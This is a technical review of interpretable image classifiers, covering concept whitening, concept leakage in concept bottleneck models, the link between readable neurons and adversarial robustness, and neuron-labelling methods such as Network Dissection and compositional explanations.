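A concept loss makes a neuron predict its concept, but other neurons in an ordinary layer can still carry information about the same concept. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, try to concentrate that information in one neuron. They treat a layer's outputs as coordinates, remove the correlations between them, and then rotate the axes until each chosen concept lies along its own axis. For outputs $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the new values are

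$$z' = Q^{T} W (z - \mu), \qquad W^{T}W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

$W$ does the decorrelating, or whitening. $Q$ is the rotation that gives images of each concept the highest average value on that concept's axis.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and there are four images:

| Image | Original values | After whitening | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Bed | 2, 4 | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
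| Street | 4, 2 | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Forest | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

Both neurons have a mean of 3, and their correlation is 0.6. Both respond to the airplane and the bed, and the two images point in nearly the same direction from the origin (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95). The whitening matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the airplane, subtracting the means gives (2, 2), and each whitened value is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The four images now form a square and the correlation is zero, but the airplane still activates both neurons. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the airplane on the first axis and the bed on the second. The values remain uncorrelated because rotating whitened data never introduces correlations.

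The concept images can come from a separate dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the main one. Chen and colleagues used labelled images of everyday objects as concepts for networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Whitening one layer changed the accuracy of four standard networks by at most 0.6 percentage points. They also compared the similarity of a layer's outputs for images of different concepts with the similarity for images of the same concept. The ratio of the first to the second was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18, 0.85 with a concept loss alone and 0.35 with whitening, so the concept loss alone separated the concepts only slightly.

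One way to check whether the network uses an axis is to shuffle that axis's values among the test images. Shuffling "airplane" increased the loss for the class "airfield" far more than shuffling unrelated concepts did. This is good evidence that the network used the "airplane" axis, but the name does not always fit what the neuron detects. With the second layer whitened, the images with the highest "airplane" values mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. A photograph of a blue bed also ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed".

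### Leakage

The main objection to both methods is concept leakage, especially of information about the class. Suppose a classifier must tell gulls from penguins using a single concept neuron, for "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the true label is always 1 and can't distinguish them. But the neuron might give 0.9 for gulls and 0.6 for penguins, whose flippers look less like wings. If the last layer multiplies this value by 20 and subtracts 15, a gull scores 3 and a penguin −3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being a gull.

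This classifier gets every species right, although using only the true concept labels would give at most 50 per cent accuracy. It also gets every concept right, because 0.6 and 0.9 both round to 1. The leak shows up when a user corrects the neuron. If someone sees a penguin's wings and changes 0.6 to 1, the score rises to 5, and the classifier gives a 99 per cent probability that the penguin is a gull.

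*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for concept $i$ as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept value reduces it. If gulls and penguins are equally common, the neuron's value removes all the uncertainty and the true label removes none, so the score is 1, the maximum.

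*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found strong leakage in networks trained on the knee X-rays with only one concept neuron each. The true value of a single concept predicts the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their neurons must have contained information beyond the concept. Independently trained networks had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as for the true concepts.

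Concept neurons can leak information about the class even in sequential training, where they are trained without class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained neurons for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on MNIST digits that included no 4s or 5s, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two neurons' outputs. Both true labels were 0 for every image, so they would have allowed only 50 per cent accuracy, but the second network reached 69 per cent. The neurons' outputs still varied slightly from image to image, and the variation followed the main way in which the digits' shapes differ.

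Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had labels for only two of them. Using only the true labels for those two, a network can rank a random "yes" above a random "no" 87.5 per cent of the time. The joint bottleneck did so 99.9 per cent of the time, so information about the third quantity had leaked into the other two neurons. Adding an unlabelled neuron to hold the missing concept did not reliably fix this.

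Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage after concept whitening. They could predict any of three digit concepts from any axis, even though the axes were uncorrelated. Uncorrelated values can still depend on each other, as a number and its square often do. Whitening also aligns only a single summary of each feature map with the concept, but later layers receive the whole map.

Measured leakage varies with the design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage score of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. Even a small average can matter, because $f$ combines many concepts. The ECBM design scored 0.002, but it computes the class from the image instead of from the concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the network uses its concept neurons to choose the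 class.

### Whether the neuron responds to the right part of the image

A neuron for wing colour should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced neurons of this kind, and the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests more directly whether neurons depend on the right region, by changing the image inside and outside the region where a concept appears.

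*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far, and it begins with the labels. Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept labels, to remove noise. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in a photograph that shows only its head. These species-wide labels agree with what people marked in the individual photographs 82 per cent of the time. The audited bottleneck matched the species-wide labels 95 per cent of the time, so it must often have predicted concepts that were not visible. It could do this by recognising the species and predicting the concepts assigned to it.

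Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels for individual photographs, without the images. The best one identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, whereas the bottleneck identified 73 per cent. Some of the gap is due to the limits of the labels rather than to leakage, because only one person labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a yes-or-no label leaves out shades of colour that an image shows. But the gap is too large to attribute the bottleneck's accuracy to the named concepts without further evidence.

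They then limited how much of the image each concept neuron could receive and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept values.

| Input to each concept value | Concepts correct | Species identified from concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
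| Patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the drop in species accuracy occurs with the first restriction, which lowers concept accuracy by only about five points. This suggests that much of the information about species came from outside the relevant part. However, the networks may differ in more than patch size, so the drops may not be due to patch size alone.

Small patches also show where each concept value comes from. With the majority-vote labels, the strongest patch was close to the right place for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. Many neurons for wings, bodies and tails responded to the head, which is the best clue to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for heads and 46 per cent for bodies, but only 8 per cent for tails and 4 per cent for legs.

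Finally, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the image that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, the concept's value fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, and a user would not have learned why from the concept values.

### Proposed repairs

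The simplest fix is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before computing the class. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as a crude limit on information. Rounding would work for the gulls and penguins, since both values become 1. It hardly helps with 112 concepts and majority-vote labels, because the pattern of 0s and 1s can identify the species. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, rounding reduced the accuracy of a classifier using the bottleneck's concept values only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent.

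Using too many concepts is a problem. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that even random, meaningless concepts preserve the separation between classes if there are roughly as many of them as numbers in the network's representation of the image. For example, 768 numbers can almost always be recovered from 768 random weighted sums of them. The paper proposes a tree of small decisions, each with a few concepts of its own, so that no single decision receives enough sums to recover the original numbers.

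*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models how concepts depend on each other and includes a test for leakage. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they contain no information about the images or classes, and retrains the network. A network that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time with ten classes. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design that takes its concepts from a language model leaked strongly.

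Unlike the methods above, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) makes a wing neuron respond to wings, by also training each concept on image regions that people have marked. For concepts that cover less than 1 per cent of the image, such as a bird's eye, its neurons hit the right region 84 per cent of the time, compared with 39 to 52 per cent for three other designs. Of these repairs, this comes closest to what a person means by "this neuron detects wings", but it needs even more labelling.

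*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing all leakage. If the concept list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a network that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Some leakage can supply the missing information, and the paper calls it benign if a user's corrections to the concepts still improve the answers. To encourage benign leakage, the training loss should include the errors that remain when all the concepts have their true values. This is a sensible compromise for a doctor who wants accurate answers and working corrections, but it gives up complete interpretability, because part of the answer depends on information that has no name.

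### Incomplete lists and concepts from language models

Labelling is expensive, and nobody can be sure that a list of concepts is complete. A list is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image gives no further information about the class. According to Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*, a skin cancer network with concept whitening appeared to have formed its own concept of an "irregular border", which the people labelling the images hadn't recorded.

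Many researchers now have a language model write the list and use a vision-language model such as CLIP to label each image with the concepts that fit it. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses GPT-4o to generate combinations of parts and attributes, then trains the network to link each one to a region of the image. This removes most of the labelling but not the other problems. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that such models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too. These models can also leak, as in a network described in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), which classifies a person as male partly because its "young" neuron encodes the name of a basketball team.

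A method from February 2026 arranges the concepts in a tree. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start from CLIP, which turns each image into 768 numbers. They represent each class by the average of its images and each broader category by the average of its members. The tree comes from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns from general to specific, or from a language model if WordNet doesn't fit. The concepts are the differences between neighbouring levels, so the method describes an image $x$ of a cat as

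$$x \approx \alpha_1 a_{\text{animal}} + \alpha_2 (a_{\text{mammal}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + \alpha_3 (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{mammal}}).$$

If all the αs are 1, the terms cancel and leave $a_{\text{cat}}$. The program starts at the top of the tree and considers only the categories directly below the current one, so it can't describe a cat as both an animal and a vehicle. It follows several promising paths at once in case an early choice is wrong. A linear classifier then computes the class from the αs.

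On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the method found the right concepts more reliably than either a concept bottleneck or a search without a tree, with similar accuracy. With only a few training images per class on ImageNet, it was also the most accurate of the interpretable methods. However, Nguyen and colleagues count a concept as right if it lies on the path to the correct class, so the results show that the method places a cat among the mammals, but not that it uses fur or whiskers to do so.

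The names of the differences are also uncertain. GPT-5 summarised the difference from "bear" to "polar bear" as thick white fur that blends with snow, based on the ten phrases closest to that difference in CLIP's representation. One of those phrases was "white cue ball", so the difference may be mostly about whiteness.

### One named layer

Even without leakage, a concept bottleneck doesn't explain how the network gets from pixels to concepts. Koh and colleagues' X-ray network does this with a ResNet-18 whose own neurons have no names, and the tree of concepts uses CLIP.

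Concept whitening works in any layer, but Chen and colleagues whitened one layer at a time and named at most seven of its axes, while a late layer of ResNet-18 has 512. They acknowledge that their method does not fully explain the network's computations, and expect that explaining every step would make the network less flexible.

A forum post, *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI*, suggests a way to extend labels to many layers. A language model would describe each neuron in the first layer and predict what values a neuron with that description should have. Training would push each neuron towards its predicted values, then freeze the layer before repeating the process on the next. This resembles Pan and Zhang's loop with a language model in place of the user. However, the loss would depend on the description, so training could improve a neuron that fits its description badly.

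The author calls this proposal "extremely speculative" and has not tested it. The author expects it to need a lot of computing power and to reduce performance, and suggests adding some unlabelled neurons to make up for the loss. Those neurons could carry whatever the labelled ones leave out. The language model might also describe a neuron wrongly after seeing only a few of its responses. One commenter on the post objects that a strong correlation between a neuron's values and a description doesn't necessarily show what the neuron does in the network. Leakage is a good reason to take this objection seriously, because later layers could use any small differences between a neuron's values and its description.

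## Whether interpretable neurons make a classifier harder to fool

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A person still sees the same thing in it. Researchers have known since 2013 that ordinary neural networks are easy to fool in this way. Pan and Zhang claim that completely human-interpretable networks are harder to fool, and they present this as the second main advantage of their method.

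### The argument and its weak step

Pan and Zhang see two causes of a classifier being fooled by small changes to an image. One is too little training data or a poor training method, and the other is how the network works. Interpretability concerns the second. People recognise a digit by the directions and positions of its strokes, and slight changes to some pixels hardly affect these. An ordinary network can use any pattern that predicts the class, including ones people would never notice. If a network relied on the same strokes and colours as people, small changes shouldn't mislead it either. Pan and Zhang believe this could reduce or even eliminate the second cause.

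The argument works for the paper's formal definition. If every result in the network stayed close to a person's on both clean and altered images, the network would be very unlikely to misclassify an image that the person classified correctly. But in the training procedure, the user approves neurons by looking at feature maps, and the procedure doesn't require maps of attacked images. A neuron that looks like a stroke detector on clean images may still respond to changes that a person would ignore.

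The hand-made vertical-line filter, with −1, 2, −1 in each of its three rows, has this flaw. Let 0 be black and 1 white. A white stroke under the middle column gives 6 and a black background gives 0. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. Darkening the stroke to 0.7 and brightening the pixels on both sides to 0.3 reduces the response to 3 × (−0.3 + 1.4 − 0.3) = 2.4. Elsewhere in the image, brightening a column of three background pixels to 0.3 produces a response of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The neuron then responds three-quarters as strongly to a faint grey line as to the altered stroke. A person would notice the grey marks but still read the digit correctly.

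### The attacks on Pan and Zhang's networks

Pan and Zhang used two attacks and limited how much each could change an image. The gradient attack, PGD, repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, while staying within the limit. The other, based on a method Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, searches for a small change that raises a wrong class's score above the right one's. The table shows the share of attacked images that each network still classified correctly.

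| Dataset and attack | Size | No constraints | Sparsity only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, gradient | 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.190 | 0.321 |
| Coloured digits, gradient | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, gradient | 0.1 | 0.712 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| MNIST, gradient | 0.2 | 0.265 | 0.355 | 0.392 |
| MNIST, gradient | 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| Coloured digits, Carlini–Wagner | 0.2 | 0.534 | 0.705 | 0.740 |
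| Coloured digits, Carlini–Wagner | 0.4 | 0.254 | 0.384 | 0.469 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.2 | 0.658 | 0.765 | 0.785 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.4 | 0.192 | 0.234 | 0.274 |

The full method did best in nearly every comparison, but the networks were still far from robust. On coloured digits, a gradient attack of size 0.2 cut all three networks' accuracy to below 4 per cent, while random guessing among nine classes would give 11 per cent. One of the three was the network whose five neurons each matched an expected colour or line. If people can still read the attacked digits, as the argument assumes, this network is not completely human-interpretable on those images by Pan and Zhang's definition.

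The figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack are higher mostly because that attack is weaker. A real attacker would choose whichever method works best, so the gradient results matter more. Even those may be too optimistic, because Pan and Zhang don't report how many steps the attack took, and more steps usually make it stronger.

### Sparsity or approval

Pan and Zhang conclude that interpretability itself helps, because the full method beats the network trained with only the sparsity term. On MNIST, with a gradient attack of size 0.2, the sparsity term raised accuracy by 0.090 and the rest of the method added 0.037. Sparsity accounts for the larger part of the gain in 12 of the 14 such comparisons across both datasets, both attacks and all attack sizes. The main exception is also the most striking result, the gradient attack of size 0.1 on coloured digits, where sparsity added 0.102 and the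 rest of the method added 0.131.

Even that remainder may not come from the user's approval. The full method also includes the correlation term and several rounds of training. Its sparsity term acts more strongly on each remaining neuron as the user approves others, so the full method probably imposed more sparsity than the "sparsity only" training did. A fairer comparison would run the same procedure with a user who approves neurons at random. If that network were equally robust, the gain would not be due to readability.

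Pan and Zhang report no repeated runs or error bars. They tested on thousands of images, so random variation in the test set can't explain a gap of 0.131. But networks trained from different random starting weights can differ in robustness, and a single run doesn't show by how much.

Defences designed to resist attacks do far better. The best known is adversarial training, which adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and Madry and colleagues developed a stronger version based on the gradient attack in 2017. Other researchers look for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given limit can alter the classifier's answer. Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, puts the best certified accuracy on MNIST at about 94 per cent for changes of up to 0.3. Pan and Zhang's full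 method classified 6 per cent of images correctly under a gradient attack of that size.

### A readable network that is easy to fool

Satkiewicz built a small network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. This experiment separates readability from robustness more clearly than Pan and Zhang's does. The network's main layer has eight learned shapes, each a recognisable piece of a 3 or a 5. The layer compares each shape with the image in 32 slightly shifted or distorted versions and keeps the best match. The output layer adds up the evidence, with positive weights for one digit's shapes and negative weights for the other's.

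When this shape layer receives the pixels directly, it is still easy to read, but attacks of size 0.3 reduce the network's accuracy to zero. Satkiewicz concludes that a model can be inherently interpretable but not robust. As with the vertical-line filter, the attacks work because the match is a weighted sum of brightness values, in which many small changes that people largely ignore add up.

To counter this, Satkiewicz uses a first layer that sorts pixels into "off", "undecided" and "on". After training, values below about 0.37 count as off and values above about 0.56 as on. In the vertical-line example, the darkened stroke at 0.7 would still count as on and the grey pixels at 0.3 as off, so the attack would have no effect. In the real network, this layer raised accuracy under attack from 0 to about 86 per cent, and another layer, which checks whether each pixel lies on a bright line, raised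 it to 92 per cent. Accuracy on clean images was 99.5 per cent. The training used no attacked images, but adding random noise to the training images was essential and contributed about 62 percentage points.

By contrast, reducing the number of shapes from eight to two lowered accuracy by only about two points. The network's robustness therefore depends mainly on how it handles brightness, not on its recognisable shapes. This still fits Pan and Zhang's definition, since people also ignore small changes in brightness. But a user who approves stroke detectors on clean images cannot check whether the network ignores such changes. A version for all ten digits reached about 80 per cent accuracy under attack, well above Pan and Zhang's result but below the best certified result.

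### Attacks on named concepts

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) designed attacks on concept bottleneck networks and proposed adversarial training as a defence. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) explains that these attacks change the input image so that a concept disappears, a new one appears, or several change at once, while the predicted class stays the same. For example, a bird classifier could name the right species but report the wrong wing colour. Measuring only the accuracy of the final answer, as Pan and Zhang did, would miss this kind of failure, which is serious for an interpretable network because the user relies on the neurons for the explanation.

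Studies disagree about whether a concept bottleneck protects a classifier's final answer. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly because the studies test different kinds of change. They used an image generator to alter either the random code behind a picture or its concepts, such as a bird's colouring. In attacks on generated birds, a concept bottleneck held up better than an ordinary ResNet-50 when they altered the code, and worse when they altered the concepts. With random changes instead of attacks, neither network had a consistent advantage. They conclude that interpretability doesn't in itself make a network robust. But their attacks work through the generator, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker edits pixels directly.

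How a network combines its concepts also affects how easily it is fooled. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) replaces the usual weighted sum of concepts with a probabilistic model and reports better results than other concept bottlenecks against three types of attack. All the networks compared have named concepts, so the names can't explain the difference.

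*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) reports a robustness gain too large to be credible. With its training method, the smallest change in concept values needed to alter the answer reportedly rises from 0.46 to over 4,200. The network has 312 concept values, each between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than about 17.7 apart. If an image needed a change of 4,200, no possible set of concept values could alter the answer, and the classifier would assign every bird to the same species.

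### Overlapping patterns

Research on superposition provides the best support for a link between readable neurons and robustness. In superposition, a network stores more patterns than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition developed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out why. Their simplest network receives several numbers, each of which is evidence for one class, and has to pick the class with the most evidence. It first compresses the input into fewer numbers. If $v_i$ is the direction that represents class $i$ in this compressed layer, the most efficient way to turn class 1 into class 2 is to change the evidence for each class $i$ in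 proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (v_2 - v_1).$$

Suppose the compressed layer has two numbers and the three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The formula gives −1 for class 1, 1 for class 2 and −1.41 for class 3. The most effective single step is therefore to reduce the evidence for class 3, even though class 3 should be irrelevant. If its direction were at right angles to the other two, its value would be 0 and reducing its evidence would have no effect.

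The experimental results matched the formula. When each class had its own direction, 1,000 attempts to change the network's answer without changing the correct answer all failed. With five numbers in the compressed layer, accuracy under attack fell from 92.0 to 33.5 per cent as the number of classes rose from five to 20.

This supports a weaker version of Pan and Zhang's argument, that keeping patterns separate removes one source of vulnerability. But the experiment's inputs are already meaningful pieces of evidence, so the network never has to find a stroke among pixels, which is the step where the vertical-line filter and Satkiewicz's shape layer fail. Stevinson and colleagues also say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. In their image classifiers, attacks still succeeded when the compressed layer had as many numbers as there were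 classes.

### Class selectivity and ordinary noise

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed a property of single neurons directly. Class selectivity measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to its favourite class than to the others:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

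where $\mu_{max}$ is its average response to the favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average response to the rest. They added the network's average selectivity to the loss, with a factor that either rewarded or penalised it, and trained 20 copies of most networks at each setting.

Higher selectivity lowered accuracy on ordinary images but made the networks more robust to gradient attacks, and the gain outweighed the loss when the attacks were strong enough. It didn't help with ordinary image damage such as noise. For a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, penalising selectivity raised average accuracy on damaged images from 13.5 to 17 per cent, while strongly rewarding it lowered accuracy.

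These repeated runs are much better evidence than Pan and Zhang's single ones, but a neuron can be readable without being very selective. Suppose a neuron for "red" in the coloured digits responds with 1 to the three red classes and 0 to the other six. Its selectivity is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6. A neuron for vertical lines would score much lower, since the digits 1, 4 and 7 all have a more or less vertical stroke. Rewarding selectivity would push training away from both neurons.

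The result for ordinary noise may also depend on which layers change. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the final features of a network so that each responded to one kind of thing. These features were more robust than ordinary ones to random noise in the images. When 90 per cent of the training labels on ImageNet-100 were wrong, they also gave higher accuracy, at 48.1 per cent compared with 34.4 per cent for ordinary features. Leavitt and Morcos changed neurons throughout the network, which might explain why they found the opposite for image noise.

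### Robust training makes neurons easier to read

Pan and Zhang start from an earlier finding that robust networks tend to learn features closer to human perception, and suggest that the reverse may hold too, which doesn't follow. The evidence for the original direction is stronger. Leavitt and Morcos found that training on attacked images raised class selectivity, and that stronger attacks raised it more. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite a 2019 study in which such training made neurons markedly easier to interpret. Their explanation is that attacks exploit overlaps between patterns, so training against attacks should reduce them.

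Gorton and Lewis compared toy networks with 100 patterns and 20 neurons, and found that the patterns overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. For ResNet-18, they used an indirect measure because nobody knows the full list of patterns in a real classifier. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. With the same number of patterns, it reconstructed the layers of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that the robust networks had less superposition. They had no way to reduce superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they couldn't test whether separating its patterns would make it harder to fool.

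## What single neurons do in ordinarily trained networks

Some neurons respond to lamps, wheels or sports fields even in networks trained only for accuracy. Surveys of ordinary networks show how common such neurons are, and therefore how much a method like Pan and Zhang's has to change those networks.

### Comparing neurons with labelled regions

Most later surveys build on the method of Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a collection of images, called Broden, with labels for about 1,200 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. To test a neuron, the program does the following:

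1. It runs all the images through the network and records the neuron's feature maps.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the values in these maps exceed.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold, $M$.
4. It compares this region with the labelled region $L$ of every concept, using the overlap score over the whole collection:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|} .$$

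The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

This cut-off is very low. Suppose the images have 200,000 pixels in total, so the neuron's active region covers 1,000. Lamps cover 1,500 pixels, and 100 pixels belong to both. The two regions together cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 100 = 2,400 pixels, and the score is 100/2,400 = 0.042. The neuron counts as a lamp detector, although 90 per cent of its active region lies elsewhere and it misses 93 per cent of the lamp area. The label has some basis, since a region of that size placed at random would share only about eight pixels with lamps. But a reader would expect a "lamp detector" to match lamps much more closely.

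Raising the cut-off would make it harder for neurons that detect large concepts to pass, because the threshold fixes the active region at 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If a concept covers 10 per cent of all pixels, even a neuron whose active region lies entirely inside it scores only 0.5/10 = 0.05. If a concept covers more than 12.5 per cent, no neuron can pass even the current cut-off of 0.04. The score is therefore better for comparing networks than for judging one neuron, and Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs left the ranking of their networks unchanged.

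They also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images with the regions where a neuron was most active highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network design from 2012, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For these neurons, raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the program's labels, because Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns that occur there. The program labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A survey of a digit classifier would need a list of strokes and corners instead of Broden's concepts.

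Single neurons are more readable than random mixtures of neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 neurons' values with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which the next layer can undo, so the network's answers need not change. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The likely reason, given in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so training favours patterns that line up with neurons.

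The rotation also shows that accuracy doesn't depend on readable neurons, since two networks can give identical answers while only one has them. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's values during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but markedly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its patterns away from the neurons.

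### Labels made of several concepts

A single word may describe a neuron poorly because the neuron responds to a broader group of things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore describes each neuron with a formula of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. The program starts with single concepts, then at each step adds one concept and keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap scores.

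In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, one neuron had the single label "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula combining three concepts raised the score to 0.12, and one combining ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula lists courts, pitches and stadiums for several sports, so "sports field" describes the neuron better than "bullring" does, although the formula excludes football fields.

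Across all neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Part of this gain is automatic, because the program can keep a shorter formula whenever a longer one doesn't help. The final average is also low. If the active region and the formula's region are equally large, a score of 0.099 means only 18 per cent of each region overlaps the other.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 neurons, or 69 per cent, responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, and that the other 40 were polysemantic. The 88 fell into these groups:

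- 50 had formulas made of related words, such as different kinds of tower.
- 28 had formulas made of unrelated words for things that look alike. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the neuron seemed to respond to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
- 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The NOT might mean that blue suppresses the neuron, which would be an encoded absence, or only that blue water excites it less.

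The vertical rails show why a person still has to look at the images, and how much depends on that person's judgement. Someone who expects a common pattern can probably find one in many odd collections of images, so the 69 per cent is a rough estimate. It also comes from a single layer.

The program can also miss the best formula, because testing every one would take too long. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds the best formula, and showed that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the earlier kind of explanation were not the best available. Even the best formula describes only the neuron's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addressed this by dividing a neuron's values into several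 ranges and finding a formula for each.

### Testing labels on new images

Concept induction looks for a concept that separates images that excite a neuron from images that don't. It needs only a list of the objects in each image, whereas *Network Dissection* needs images with labelled pixels. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied concept induction to a network that classifies images from the SUN2012 collection into ten kinds of scene and is 92.7 per cent accurate on validation images.

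Sen Sarma and colleagues examined the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer. For each neuron, they collected one set of images that produced at least 80 per cent of its highest activation and another set that produced at most 20 per cent. A program then searched a hierarchy of concepts based on Wikipedia for the one that best separated the two sets, and this concept became the neuron's label. To test the label, they searched for it on Google Images and confirmed it if at least 80 per cent of the new images activated the neuron.

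They confirmed 32 of the 64 labels. For 29 of those neurons, a statistical test on further images found significantly stronger responses to the named concept than to the others. In an earlier study with a different network and dataset, the same procedure had confirmed 19 neurons. New images make this a better test than scoring a label on the images that suggested it, as Tang and colleagues did. But the neurons also responded to many other things:

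| Neuron's label | Images of this concept that activate it | Images of other concepts that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
| Skyscraper | 100% | 67% |
| Fence | 99% | 78% |

The last column must give the share of images of other concepts that activate the neuron at all, because the neuron's reported median response to those images is above zero exactly when the figure in that column is above 50 per cent. The paper's wording alone leaves it unclear whether the column counts images of other concepts or responses of other neurons.

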